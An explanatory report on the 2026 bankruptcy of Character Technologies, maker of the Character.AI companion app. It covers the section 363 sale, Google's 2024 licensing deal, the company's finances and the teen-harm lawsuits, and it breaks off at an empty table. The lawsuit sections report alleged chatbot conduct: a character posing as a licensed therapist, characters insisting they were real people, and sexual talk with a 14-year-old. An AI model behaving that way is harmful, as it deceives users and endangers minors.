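# The bankruptcy of Character Technologies, maker of Character.AI

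## The company, the app and how a Chapter 11 sale works

Character Technologies, Inc. is the American start-up behind Character.AI, an app for long conversations with invented characters whose lines an AI model writes. On 12 October 2026 the company filed for bankruptcy in Delaware under Chapter 11 of US bankruptcy law, which lets a company keep operating while a court supervises its reorganisation or sale. At an auction on 1 December, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company only weeks old, won the app. Disney won a licence to some of the technology, plus certain legal claims, for $20 million. By then, most of the staff had accepted jobs at Disney. As of 6 December 2026 neither sale is final. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company said that the court would hear both sales on 7 and 8 December and that the company expected to close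 them around 31 December.

Character Technologies is the company that owes the money and is in bankruptcy court, and Character.AI is its app, though the company often writes "Character.ai" for both. Character Technologies has told the court that it will probably shut down its operations after a sale, according to Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai loses 66 of its 86 staff to Disney*, an article on the trade-news site PPC Land. Smirks and Pangs, however, is buying the app to keep it running.

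### An app for talking with invented characters

Character.AI is a companion chatbot, designed for continuing, personal conversation with an invented character. It runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from vast quantities of text to predict which words come next. General assistants such as ChatGPT run on the same sort of program. In a May 2026 complaint against the company, the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania said Character.AI differs in that users create the characters and give each one a personality, and other users then talk with them. The creator writes a name, a greeting and a description, and the model receives that text along with the conversation so far, so its predictions come out in the character's manner. A character may be an imaginary friend, a figure from a film or a supposed therapist. By Pennsylvania's count, users had made more than 18 million characters.

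A conversation with a character can run for weeks or months. The model does not change between messages. The character seems to remember the user because the company stores the earlier messages and the software gives the model some of that text each time the user writes. The stored chats are therefore part of the product, and if a buyer took the app without them, the characters would have no record of their past conversations with users. Character Technologies says that passing user information to the new owner lets existing users keep access to their accounts, characters and chat histories. But the chats are also unusually intimate for company property, because people tell a companion things they would rarely tell a shop. On the day of the filing, the company reminded users in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that they could export their data or delete their accounts.

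Character.AI's users spend a lot of time on the app. *Investing in Character.AI* (2023), by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), put the average at two hours a day. Karandeep Anand, a later chief executive, gave a figure of 80 minutes, which The Decoder's *Character.ai keeps young people glued to their smartphones* compared with 95 minutes for TikTok and 70 for Instagram. As an investor and a chief executive, both sources had reason to favor high figures, and a small group of very heavy users can raise an average. Still, even the lower figure is comparable to those of the largest social apps.

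### Founders, money and users

Two former Google researchers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded Character Technologies in November 2021, according to Contrary Research's company profile, *Character.AI*. Shazeer had co-written the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. De Freitas had created a chatbot called Meena at Google and then led work on LaMDA, the dialogue model that Google later used for its chatbot Bard. Both men returned to Google in 2024, when Google also licensed the start-up's technology.

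In 2023 the company raised $150 million at a valuation of $1 billion, in a round that a16z led (Koebler, 2026, *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*). The valuation was the share price multiplied by the number of shares, so only the $150 million was money the company could spend. Part of a16z's case for investing was what it called a "data flywheel", a loop in which more users yield more data, the data help to improve the product, and the better product draws more users. a16z could point to some early evidence, since users of the test version had made 2.7 million characters in five months. On this view, the chats were valuable to the company as well as to the people who wrote them.

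The company puts the two winning bids of December 2026 at a little over $52 million in total, about a twentieth of its 2023 valuation. The 2023 investors, however, were also paying for two founders who have since left.

The app peaked at around 28 million monthly users in mid-2024 and fell to 20 million by early 2025, according to the blog RoboRhythms. No other source gives a peak figure, so it is best treated as a rough guess. The 20 million figure is better supported, since Anand gave the same number as chief executive and Pennsylvania's complaint gives more than 20 million monthly users worldwide.

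For October 2026 there is no equally clean number, because the figures in circulation count different things:

- The largest is 163 million, the company's total of users, which Rijo (2026) reported in *Character.ai says its 163 million users are not bankruptcy creditors*. A total of this kind says little about how many people still open the app.
- About 21 million user accounts are part of the sale of the app, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). An account can sit unused for years, so this is not a count of active users either.
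- State attorneys general cited 12 million users later in October, as Rijo (2026) reported in *39 states and DC say Character.ai user data needs a privacy ombudsman*.

The 12 million figure looks closest to a count of active users around the time of the filing, but no time period is given, so it is unclear whether the figure is monthly. If it is, Character.AI had lost more than half of its users since the peak.

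### Chapter 11, the debtor and the estate

A failing company has two main routes through US bankruptcy law. Under Chapter 7, a court-supervised trustee takes over, normally closes the business and sells what is left. Under Chapter 11, the business stays open while it rearranges its debts or looks for a buyer. Character Technologies chose Chapter 11 and said at the start that it would wind the app down if nobody made a workable offer to run it. After the filing, subscriptions stayed active and billing continued as before. Subscribers stop paying when an app shuts down, and users who have found another app may not come back, so a closed Character.AI would probably have sold for much less than an open one.

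Once a company files, it is called the "debtor". Its managers usually stay in charge, but they must act in the interest of the creditors, the people and firms it owes money to, and they need the court's permission for anything out of the ordinary. On its first day in court, Character Technologies asked for permission to keep its existing bank accounts, pay wages it already owed when it filed, and end its lease on a New York office. The US Trustee, a Justice Department official, watches over such cases. A judge can also replace the managers with a trustee, for instance after fraud, but nobody had asked for one when the case began, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), which draws on the first court papers. Judge Brendan Shannon presides over the case, number 26-11603.

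The filing also creates an "estate", the pool of property from which creditors will eventually be paid. It includes nearly everything the debtor owned when it filed. Character Technologies' estate included about $59.4 million in the bank, the app, the brand, the AI models and the company's contracts. A right to sue someone else is also property, so Disney's purchase can include "certain legal claims". The filing also triggers an automatic stay, which halts most lawsuits against the debtor. Without it, the first creditor to win a judgment could empty the pool before the others collected anything.

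Creditors include people with undecided lawsuits against the company as well as those with unpaid invoices. Such a lawsuit counts as a claim in the bankruptcy even if the company disputes it. Character Technologies told the court that it had more than 200 parties on its list of creditors. It left its users off that list and proposed to tell them about the case through blog posts and links in the app rather than by mail. BNN Bloomberg's *Character.AI files for bankruptcy, sells assets to Disney for US$20 million* (2026), a Reuters story, gives an estimate of between $50 million and $100 million for the company's debts and the same range for its assets. The petition form offers only broad ranges, so these entries do not show whether the debts exceed the assets. US law allows a company to file even if they do not, and a company that still has money may have good reason to file if the money is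 running out.

### Selling property under section 363

A Chapter 11 case traditionally ends with a plan of reorganisation, which creditors vote on and which can take many months. Section 363 of the Bankruptcy Code allows a faster sale. The debtor may sell property, even nearly all of it, before there is a plan, if it gives notice and the judge approves after a hearing. Creditors can object to the sale but do not vote on it. The judge usually considers whether the debtor has a sound business reason for selling, whether it looked hard enough for buyers, and whether the buyer acted in good faith. Character Technologies planned to close its sale about eleven weeks after filing for bankruptcy.

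Buyers like these sales chiefly because the assets are sold "free and clear" of old claims. In *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company gave notice that it would sell its assets "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances", as far as section 363 allows. A lien is a creditor's right over a particular piece of property, such as a mortgage. In an ordinary purchase, a lien follows the property to its new owner, and sometimes a lawsuit does too, if the buyer simply carries on the seller's business. In a free-and-clear sale, the old claims attach to the money the buyer paid instead of the property. The reasoning is that bidders will offer more for an app if they don't have to deal with its former owner's creditors, and that the higher price then benefits those creditors.

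The statute permits a free-and-clear sale only if at least one of five conditions holds, for example, if the claim holder consents or the claim is in genuine dispute. Lawyers have argued for decades over whether such a sale also clears injury and discrimination claims, which give the claimant no right over any particular piece of property. The federal appeals court whose rulings bind the Delaware bankruptcy court took a broad view in 2003, when it upheld the sale of Trans World Airlines to American Airlines free of discrimination claims by TWA's workers. The buyer remains liable for its own conduct under any sale order, so a person harmed by a chatbot after the closing has a new claim against the new owner.

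An auction sets the price, and most such auctions start with a "stalking horse", a first bidder who signs a contract before the auction and so sets the minimum that others must beat. The debtor also gets a draft contract that rivals can copy. The stalking horse pays lawyers and engineers to examine the business and may then lose to a rival who benefits from that work. Courts therefore often let the debtor promise a losing stalking horse a fee, though too large a fee can deter rivals from bidding.

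Character Technologies ended up with two stalking horses, Disney for the licence package and Smirks and Pangs for the app package. The packages could go to different buyers because Disney's licence is non-exclusive, which lets both Disney and the app's owner use the licensed technology. The company also named a backup bidder for the app, Immersive Holdings LLC, which is entitled to buy it if the deal with Smirks and Pangs falls through.

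### Who gets paid first

Bankruptcy law ranks the creditors. A secured creditor, such as a bank with a mortgage on a factory, has a right over particular property (the collateral) and is paid first from its proceeds. From the rest, the estate pays the costs of the bankruptcy, including the lawyers, the investment bankers and the debtor's bills since filing. Then it pays creditors to whom Congress has given priority, such as tax authorities and employees owed recent wages (up to a cap). Ordinary unsecured creditors share whatever remains. They include suppliers and, usually, people with claims for damages, such as families who have sued over harm to their children. Shareholders come last. Unless the creditors agree otherwise, each rank must be paid in full before the next receives anything, and creditors within a rank all receive the same fraction of what they are owed.

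A hypothetical maker of garden lamps owes $6 million to a bank, with everything it owns as collateral, and $12 million to suppliers, who have no collateral. A stalking horse signs a contract to buy the business for $8 million, but a rival wins the auction with a bid of $10 million. Leaving legal costs aside, the bank takes its $6 million and the suppliers divide the other $4 million, about 33 cents for each dollar of debt. At the first price they would have divided $2 million and received about 17 cents. The suppliers get the whole gain from the higher bid, because the bank is repaid in full and the owners get nothing at either price. A customer burned by an old lamp would have to share the $4 million with the suppliers and could not normally sue the new owner.

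A buyer can offer more than cash. For example, it may agree to take over some of the debtor's debts, and those creditors can then look to the buyer for payment. The winning bid for Character.AI includes $24.7 million in cash, and the company values the whole bid at over $32 million. When a sale closes, the cash goes into the estate. Creditors are paid from it only after the court approves a way of distributing it, usually through a plan or by moving the case to Chapter 7.

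### Dates of the case

Most of the dates below come from the company's notices. The date of the states' first notice comes from Bot Mutiny, and the date of their November filing comes from Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*. The date Smirks and Pangs became a stalking horse comes from Faisal (2026), in *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction*.

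| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 September | Disney and Character Technologies sign an agreement on transition services |
| 12 October | Character Technologies files for Chapter 11 in Delaware |
| 13 October | Disney's stalking-horse agreement for the licence takes its date |
| 14 October | A coalition of state attorneys general files a notice in the case |
| 4 November | The court approves the rules for bidding |
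| 14 November | Smirks and Pangs becomes the stalking horse for the app |
| 20 November | State attorneys general make a further filing on the sale |
| 24 November | Deadline for bids |
| 1 December | Auction |
| 7 and 8 December | Court hearing on both sales, first set for 3 and 4 December |
| About 31 December | Planned closing of both sales |

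## Google's 2024 licensing and hiring deal

On 2 August 2024, a little over two years before it filed for bankruptcy, Character Technologies announced that its founders were returning to Google and that Google would license its language models. This was a licence-and-hire deal, in which a large company licenses a start-up's technology and hires its key people without buying the start-up. Two of Google's rivals had already made such deals that year, although *What this bankruptcy says about AI startups*, an NPR article (McKim, 2026), describes Google's route as "unique". Microsoft made a $650 million deal with Inflection AI in March, and Amazon hired founders and staff from Adept in June, according to Tech Monitor. Google's deal was by far the largest of its kind at the time, as the technology columnist M.G. Siegler (2026) noted in *A Couple Elephants in the Character.AI Bankruptcy Room*.

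### What Google got

Google received a non-exclusive licence to Character Technologies' "current" language model technology, according to The Decoder's *Google acquires key AI talent and tech from Character.AI*. The company could therefore keep using the models and license its technology to others, as it is now doing with Disney. The word "current" suggests that Google had no right to technology the company built later.

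Google also hired both founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and part of the research team. Character Technologies said that most of its staff would stay. *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that "dozens" of employees left with the founders. It dates the departures to September 2024, but that is when the deal's price became public.

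The Wall Street Journal reported that Google had paid $2.7 billion (Kruppa and Thomas, 2024). The money was officially for the licence, but according to the Journal, people inside Google widely saw Shazeer's return as the main reason for paying it. Google employees who worked on AI told the Journal they did not know what the company would do with the licensed technology. Shazeer became a vice president, supervised a handful of people and worked on Gemini, Google's main family of AI models. Google confirmed the $2.7 billion deal at the end of October (The Information, 2024).

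News broke in June 2026 that Shazeer was leaving for OpenAI, so Google got less than two years of work from him. Siegler concludes that the deal was a disaster for Google too, and calls the licence "effectively worthless". Disney is paying $20 million for its own licence and some legal claims, which suggests that the technology was never worth anything near $2.7 billion. But that price is weak evidence of what the models were worth in 2024, because AI changes a lot in two years.

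### Where the $2.7 billion went

Neither company has published a full breakdown of the payment. Investors sold their shares as part of the deal, according to Bloomberg's *Character.AI Co-Founders Hired by Google in Licensing Deal* (2024). Press reports at the time said the share price valued the company at about $2.5 billion. Investors who bought in March 2023, at a $1 billion valuation, got back about two and a half times their money in under a year and a half. They may have hoped for more, since the company was reportedly discussing a funding round at a valuation above $5 billion in September 2023, but that round never happened, as Fortune (2024) reported.

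Shazeer made hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Entrepreneur's *Google Is Paying $2.7 Billion to Reportedly Rehire an Early Employee*, which summarises the Journal's reporting. Neither De Freitas's share nor the amount that went to other staff is public. The employees who stayed ended up owning the company, which had roughly 70 people by 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs*.

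These reports are consistent if Google paid the fee to Character Technologies and the company used most of it to buy back its own shares. The investors would then have received cash, and the remaining employees would have owned the shares that were left. Google would have spent $2.7 billion without owning any part of the company.

The amount that stayed in the company matters most for the bankruptcy, but it is also the least certain. The company said in August 2024 that it would receive more funding as part of the deal but did not say how much, according to Reuters' *Google signs licencing deal with Character.AI* (2024). Subtracting the $2.5 billion valuation from the $2.7 billion payment does not reliably give this amount, because the valuation covers all the shares, including any that employees kept, and the payment may have included money to keep the researchers at Google.

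Figures from the bankruptcy allow a rough estimate of the minimum. Colin Adams, the present chief executive, gave them in a sworn declaration, which Bot Mutiny summarises from Koebler's reporting:

- Computing power cost $10 million a month in 2025 and $56.1 million in the first eight months of 2026, or about $176 million over the twenty months.
- Salaries and benefits came to $19.7 million in those eight months of 2026.
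- Revenue from all sources peaked at $5.3 million a month, so over twenty months it cannot have exceeded $106 million.

On these numbers, the company spent at least $90 million more than it earned and still had $59.4 million in the bank when it filed. It must therefore have had around $150 million at the start of 2025, or raised some of that later. The real total is probably higher, because the estimate leaves out 2025 salaries and all legal bills and assumes record revenue every month, though unpaid bills would lower it somewhat.

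Even twice that sum would be about a ninth of what Google paid. By August 2026 the company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, so each additional $100 million left in the business would have kept it going for about a year.

### Giving up its own models

Developers train a large language model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text. This stage takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months and uses most of the training budget. In post-training, developers adjust the model with a much smaller set of examples and ratings, for instance to make it stay in character. A company that does only post-training can start from someone else's model. Some developers release "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and modify because the numbers that make up the model, called its weights, are published.

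Character Technologies had done both pre-training and post-training itself. In August 2024 it announced that it would put more resources into post-training and might use "our own or externally available" models, according to Neowin's *Character.AI's founders to rejoin Google but chatbot firm will also get funding*. Dominic Perella, the interim chief executive, soon told the Financial Times that the company had mostly stopped trying to compete with richer rivals in building AI models, according to Capital Brief's *Character.ai quits AI model race after $4b Google deal* (the headline is in Australian dollars). The company later used open-weight models from Meta, the Chinese company DeepSeek and others, according to Sacra's *Character.AI Loses Proprietary Model Control*.

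When the company gave up its own models, it also gave up its original purpose. The founders had seen the app as a step towards a much larger goal. In 2023 they spoke of "personalized superintelligence", and the company was betting that its new models would bring it closer to artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do important tasks as well as a person). Futurism reported that by 2025 the company described its aim as "AI entertainment". In its bankruptcy papers, it calls itself an AI entertainment platform.

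After the change, rivals could download the same models that Character Technologies used. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, argues that this left the company with little that they could not copy, but it still had its brand, millions of characters and years of chats. It could also use what it learned from those chats in post-training, so the "data flywheel" that a16z had described in 2023 could continue. However, it no longer had the team that had designed its models, or a good argument for investors who wanted to own part of a leading AI laboratory.

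The change reduced computing costs, which fell from $13.8 million a month in 2024 to $10 million in 2025 and about $7 million in the first eight months of 2026. Adams credits the move to open-weight models and to cheaper chips for running them. The app was probably also losing users, which would have lowered costs anyway. But even without pre-training, the company still had to pay for the computing behind every reply, and that alone cost more than its revenue.

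### Four chief executives

Shazeer was chief executive until the deal. Perella, the company's general counsel, then took over as interim chief. He had previously been a long-time executive at Snap, the maker of Snapchat. Perella ran the company until mid-2025, when Karandeep Anand, a former Meta executive, became permanent chief executive.

Anand stayed for little more than a year. Disney, one of the buyers in the bankruptcy, hired him in September 2026 as its first chief technology officer. He started there in early October, about ten days before the bankruptcy became public. Adams succeeded him as the company's fourth chief executive in just over two years, and had been in the job for less than a month when the company filed.

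### The antitrust question

In the United States, a company buying shares or assets above a certain value ($119.5 million in 2024) must notify the government and wait, usually for 30 days, before completing the purchase. Hiring people does not trigger this rule, and a non-exclusive licence generally does not either. Kruppa and Thomas pointed out that such deals let large companies hire sought-after researchers without waiting for the approval a formal acquisition needs.

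Regulators can investigate a deal even if nobody had to report it. When Google announced its deal, US and UK authorities were reportedly already examining Microsoft's deal with Inflection (SiliconANGLE, 2024). In September 2024, the UK regulator decided that the Microsoft deal counted as a merger even though Microsoft had not bought Inflection, so UK merger law can cover deals structured this way. The regulator then cleared the deal because it did not expect serious harm to competition.

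News outlets reported in May 2025 that the US Justice Department was examining whether Google had structured the deal to avoid a merger review. Google answered that it held no stake in Character Technologies, which remained a separate company. As far as is publicly known, the inquiry has not led to a case. A useful remedy would be hard to find now, because Google never owned Character Technologies and so cannot be ordered to sell it, and Shazeer no longer works at Google.

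### Did the deal ruin the company or keep it alive?

Siegler blames Google for much of what followed, saying it "gutted" the company by taking Shazeer and several of his best people. By the time the company faced lawsuits over harm to young users, its founders had left. Siegler argues that the people best able to deal with the app's problems had gone. He does not claim that the deal caused the harm, since the problems had begun earlier.

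Some of the later evidence fits this view. The company stopped building the technology it was known for. According to Adams, many employees later quit because they "began questioning Character's long-term viability". User numbers seem to have peaked around the time of the deal. But the first widely reported lawsuit over a teenager's death followed within three months, so the deal may have had little to do with the decline.

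The other reading is that the business was already failing, and that Google's money paid off the investors and kept it running for two more years. The Journal reported that the start-up had begun to struggle before Google stepped in. Before the deal, Kalley Huang wrote in The Information that the company's head start had shrunk as larger rivals entered its market. Adams told the court that the company had struggled with profitability "at all times", which includes the years under Shazeer. Koebler reports that, according to the company, the business would have been unsustainable even without its legal problems. Adams and the company have some reason to describe the failure this way, because it puts less blame on management's decisions.

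At $13.8 million a month, computing power alone cost about $166 million in 2024, more than the $150 million the company had raised the year before. Subscription revenue never exceeded $2.8 million a month. Without Google, the company would have needed another large investment very soon, and talks about a $5 billion valuation had already failed.

The deal probably did not cause the losses, since they began before it and shrank afterwards. Siegler's argument better explains why nobody put up the money to cover them. Investors can tolerate years of losses at an AI company if they believe its researchers will build something far more valuable. After August 2024, Character Technologies could only offer them an entertainment app that lost money. In 2025 its executives discussed raising a few hundred million dollars at a valuation of more than $1 billion, as PYMNTS reported, and they also talked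 to possible buyers. Shazeer might have raised that money more easily, but he would not necessarily have spent less of it.

Using the $2.7 billion differently could also have changed the outcome. The early investors got their money 26 months before the filing, though in a bankruptcy they would have been paid last. Suppliers and families with claims against the company now have to seek payment from what is left.

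### Google and the bankruptcy case

Adams does not blame Google in the parts of the declaration that have become public. The company attributes its bankruptcy to high costs, along with possible liability from lawsuits and the demands of regulators. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* also reports that the company emphasized development costs.

It is unclear whether Character Technologies owes Google anything. The company announced in 2023 that it would use Google's cloud computing service, so Google was once a supplier, but the later move to cheaper chips may have taken that work elsewhere. Google was also a co-defendant in the families' lawsuits. In January 2026, the two companies agreed in principle to settle several of them (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). If Google paid more than its share, it might be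 able to claim part of the money back from Character Technologies, which would make it a creditor.

The estate could in theory sue Google as well. Bankruptcy law lets an estate recover some payments that a company made before it failed, even if nobody meant to cheat the creditors. The company must have received too little in return and been either insolvent at the time or left with too little money to carry on. The federal rule covers the two years before the filing, so it misses the August 2024 deal by about two months. State laws that the estate can also use usually cover four years, which would include the deal.

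A claim against Google would be difficult because it is hard to argue that $2.7 billion was too little for a licence and some staff. The payments to shareholders look easier to challenge, because when a company buys back its own shares, it spends cash and its creditors get nothing of value in exchange. But the estate would have to show that the deal left the company insolvent or badly short of money, which may be hard because the company went on operating for more than two years. Federal law also protects many payments for shares that pass through a bank or broker. No such claim over the 2024 deal is publicly known.

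## Lawsuits and regulation before the filing

When Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy, its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). Much of the legal trouble began with the death of a 14-year-old boy in Florida in February 2024. His mother sued that October, other families followed, and several states began investigating because of her case. By 12 October 2026, the company had agreed to settle with five families, and two states had sued it. None of these cases had gone to trial, so nearly everything below about what the chatbots did is an allegation.

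### The death of Sewell Setzer III

Sewell Setzer III started using Character.AI in April 2023, shortly after he turned 14. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025) sets out his mother's account of what followed. Judge Anne Conway was deciding whether the case could go ahead, and at that stage a judge has to assume the plaintiff's account is true.

Sewell talked mostly with characters based on Daenerys and Rhaenyra Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*, and some of the conversations were romantic or sexual. He also used a character that called itself a licensed therapist. In a journal he wrote that he could not go a day without the Daenerys character and felt he had fallen in love with it. He spent more time alone, left his school basketball team and began paying $9.99 a month for the premium version. His parents took him to a therapist, who diagnosed anxiety and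 a mood disorder. The therapist did not know about Character.AI and thought social media was the cause.

On 23 February 2024 his parents took his phone away. He found it five days later and exchanged a few messages with the Daenerys character. He wrote about coming home to it, and the character asked him to do so. He died by suicide soon afterwards. Those last messages do not mention suicide, but his mother, Megan Garcia, alleges that characters had discussed suicide with him before.

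Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google in federal court. A wrongful death claim lets a family recover damages for a death that someone else wrongfully caused, so she had to show what the wrong was. She offered several theories:

- **Defective design.** The app did not check users' ages, gave them no proper way to report a character or to shut out indecent content, and made the characters seem human. They wrote "Uhm", appeared to be typing, and often insisted that they were real people.
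- **Failure to warn.** Garcia says she would have stopped her son from using the app if she had known the dangers. Until August 2024 it carried an age rating of 12 and over.
- **Negligence.** The company released the app although it knew of the risks.

She also accused the defendants of deceiving consumers and unfairly profiting from her son's subscription and data. She sought damages and a court order changing how the chatbots work.

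### The May 2025 ruling on speech and products

The defendants asked Conway to dismiss the case, arguing mainly that the First Amendment protects what the chatbots write. American courts have rejected many suits that blamed a game, film or song for a death, because awarding damages for harmful ideas would restrict speech. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, says a "mountain" of earlier cases supports the company's argument (*Free speech or culpable conduct*).

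Character Technologies argued that its users had a right to receive the characters' words, and that it could defend this right for them. It did not argue that it was the speaker. Conway agreed that the company could defend its users' rights, comparing it to a beer seller whom the Supreme Court had allowed to do the same for its customers. But the company still had to show that the chatbot's output was speech, and in May 2025 Conway wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold "at this stage" that it was.

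The company had compared its characters to those in video games, which the First Amendment protects. Conway replied that courts protect games because they communicate ideas, as books and plays do, and that the defendants had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM" (a large language model) do the same. She relied on a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett about social media companies that remove posts. If a company writes rules to remove posts with a certain message, the software carries out a human choice. Barrett asked whether any person makes that choice if the company instead tells an AI model to remove whatever is "hateful". Conway thought Character.AI's output looked more like the second case.

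In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Goldman calls this plainly wrong because speech is words strung together. He thinks the only question for the court was whose speech it was. He also points out that Barrett was writing for herself, not for the Supreme Court. The free-speech group FIRE, in its page on *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.*, also criticizes the court's "cursory analysis".

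Goldman's point about the words themselves is well supported, but his account of the defence helps to explain the ruling. By relying on the listeners' rights, the company avoided saying who was speaking. He suspects it wanted to remain free to deny being a publisher in other cases, such as a defamation suit over a character's words. Conway therefore had to rule on speech whose speaker the company had not identified. A company that openly claimed its characters' lines as its own expression might do better before another judge, but it would then find it harder to disown them.

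The second dispute was whether Character.AI is a product. Under Florida's strict liability rule, the maker of a defective product can be liable even if it was careful. The rule was made for things like cars and water heaters, and the company said its app was a service. Conway held that the app is a product where Garcia's claims concern its design, such as the missing age checks, but not where they concern the "ideas or expressions" in it. She reasoned that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects".

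A chatbot's design is hard to separate from what it says, because a character's humanlike manner is a design choice that users meet only in its words. Goldman calls the distinction "nonsensical" and adds that an app cannot be defective for lacking age checks if the First Amendment forbids the government to require them. The argument about age checks soon became weaker, when the Supreme Court in June 2025 upheld a Texas law that makes pornographic websites check their visitors' ages, although the ruling did not address chatbots.

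On negligence, the company argued that it had no duty to prevent a suicide, since Florida law normally imposes that duty only on those with custody of a person, such as a hospital. Conway agreed that running an app is not custody, but she found a duty because anyone who creates a foreseeable risk to others, and can control it, must take precautions. She dismissed only the claim of intentionally inflicting emotional distress on Garcia. Florida courts usually require offensive physical contact for such a claim, and Garcia had not been present during the chats.

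The ruling let the case continue but did not determine what had caused Sewell's death. Lawyers for the developers had warned that denying First Amendment protection to chatbots could have a "chilling effect" on the AI industry, according to an Associated Press report republished by the Free Speech Center. The company said it cared deeply about its users' safety.

### Why Garcia also sued Google

Google told the court that it had neither made nor distributed Character.AI and had only invested in the start-up and sold it services. Conway allowed Garcia to pursue two theories of liability against Google.

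The first theory treats Google as the maker of a component. A firm that supplies a part can be liable for the finished product if the part is defective, or if the firm played a substantial role in integrating the part and this made the product defective. Garcia alleged that the founders had first built the underlying model at Google, that Google had contributed technology to the app, and that the app could not have run without Google's chips. Google received a convertible note (a loan that the lender can turn into shares) for its cloud services, and gave up the note as part of the August 2024 deal.

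The second theory, aiding and abetting, requires that Google actually knew of the wrongdoing and gave substantial help. To show knowledge, Garcia cited Google employees' warnings that people might "ascribe too much meaning" to a language model's text. She also alleged that Google had refused in 2021 to release LaMDA, the founders' earlier chatbot model, because of its safety and fairness policies. On substantial help, the Supreme Court had ruled in 2023 that Twitter was not liable for terrorists who used its service like everyone else. Conway thought Google's case was different because it had tailored its cloud services to the start-up's needs.

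Goldman objects that a warning from 2021 is weak evidence of what Google knew later, since either company might have dealt with the problem in the meantime. He also fears that anyone who supplies a language model could become liable for whatever others build with it. Conway's ruling is somewhat narrower than that. She said that Google would not count as a component maker if the start-up had merely used similar technology that Google had made public. She did not have to decide whether the developer of an open-weight model would be liable if someone else built it into a companion app.

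Garcia also accused the founders of setting up the company to get around Google's safety rules and later leaving behind "a shell of a company". Both founders argued that the Florida court had no jurisdiction over them. Judge Conway gave Garcia time to collect evidence on that point and let the founders raise it again after 90 days.

### The other families and the January 2026 settlements

Other parents made similar claims, accusing the company of exposing children to sexual content and encouraging suicide, self-harm or violence (Maxwell, 2026, *Disney Offers $20 Million for Character.ai Intellectual Property Amid Bankruptcy*). A Texas suit from December 2024 concerned an autistic 17-year-old boy and an 11-year-old girl. In September 2025, the parents of Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Colorado who had died by suicide in 2023, also sued. Each family would have had to prove what caused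 the harm to its own child.

On 7 January 2026 the parties in Garcia's case told the court that they had reached a "mediated settlement in principle" of all claims between them, Dawn reported. The agreement covered Character Technologies, both founders and Google. The same defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, according to ABC17 News. The parties asked the federal courts to pause the cases while they completed the agreements (MLex, *Google, Character.AI settle wrongful death lawsuits filed by parents*, 2026).

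The settlement terms are not public, and outsiders do not know how much the families were to receive, how Google and Character Technologies divided the cost, or whether the company had paid its share by October. About a week after the settlement, the company and the Social Media Victims Law Center, which represented the families, said in a joint statement that they would keep working together on youth safety.

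Because of the settlements, no jury will decide whether Character.AI contributed to Sewell's death. The May 2025 ruling remains one trial judge's preliminary view, which other courts do not have to follow. In federal court, a defendant has no automatic right to appeal when a judge refuses to dismiss a case, and the settlement removed the reason for a later appeal.

It is unclear how many private suits were still open on 12 October 2026. The settlements bind only the families who agreed to them, and the company cited possible liability from lawsuits as one reason for filing.

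### The end of open-ended chat for under-18s

The company responded to the first suits with measures such as pop-ups that directed users to mental health services. On 29 October 2025, a year after Garcia sued, it announced that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended conversations with characters, starting in late November. They could still make videos and use Stories, a feature in which the user chooses characters and a situation and the app produces a scene.

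This removed the app's main use for teenagers, and the company gave up part of its audience. Giella (2026), in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*, reports that the company described these as "extraordinary steps" that were in many respects "more conservative than our peers". In 2026 the company added measures including closer monitoring of conversations and more help for users who mention suicide or self-harm.

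A limit for minors works only if the company knows which users are minors, and until then it had mostly relied on the birthdates users typed in. It now introduced age assurance, as the industry calls it. Its own software estimates from users' activity whether they are likely to be under 18, and an outside service can check a selfie or identity document if there is doubt. Such software misses some teenagers and flags some adults, who then have to prove their age by giving more personal data to a company that already holds their private chats.

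Critics said the change left large gaps. Kentucky sued six weeks after the limit took effect, and the Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that children could still reach open-ended chat by entering a false birthdate. It also alleges that Stories showed minors explicit relationships and violence, and that the app lacked parental controls and adequate filters. If the claim about birthdates is right, the age checks did very little at that point. Kentucky does not say how often they failed, though a test with new accounts could show this.

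Others worried about the teenagers who did lose access. California's public health department advised parents to watch their children's mental health as the limit took effect, Maxwell reports. Jodi Halpern, a bioethicist at UC Berkeley, warned that some children might feel "like their best friend just died". Her warning fits the families' claim that the app created strong attachments, though it is an expert's expectation, not a measurement. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a group that rates technology for families, pointed out that teenagers could switch to other companion apps.

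The company introduced this safety measure after Sewell died, but a jury might not have been allowed to treat it as proof that the earlier product was defective. US rules of evidence generally stop plaintiffs from using later safety measures that way, because companies might otherwise hesitate to fix their products.

### Federal and state investigations

Garcia had to connect the app to her son's death. A government suing under a consumer protection or licensing law often doesn't have to prove that anyone was injured, because deceptive conduct can violate such a law by itself. State cases were therefore a different threat, and the settlements with the families did not end them.

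The table lists the main government actions. For Kentucky, the laws come from Swift (2026) and the remedies from Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*.

| Action | Law | What the government wanted | Position on 12 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
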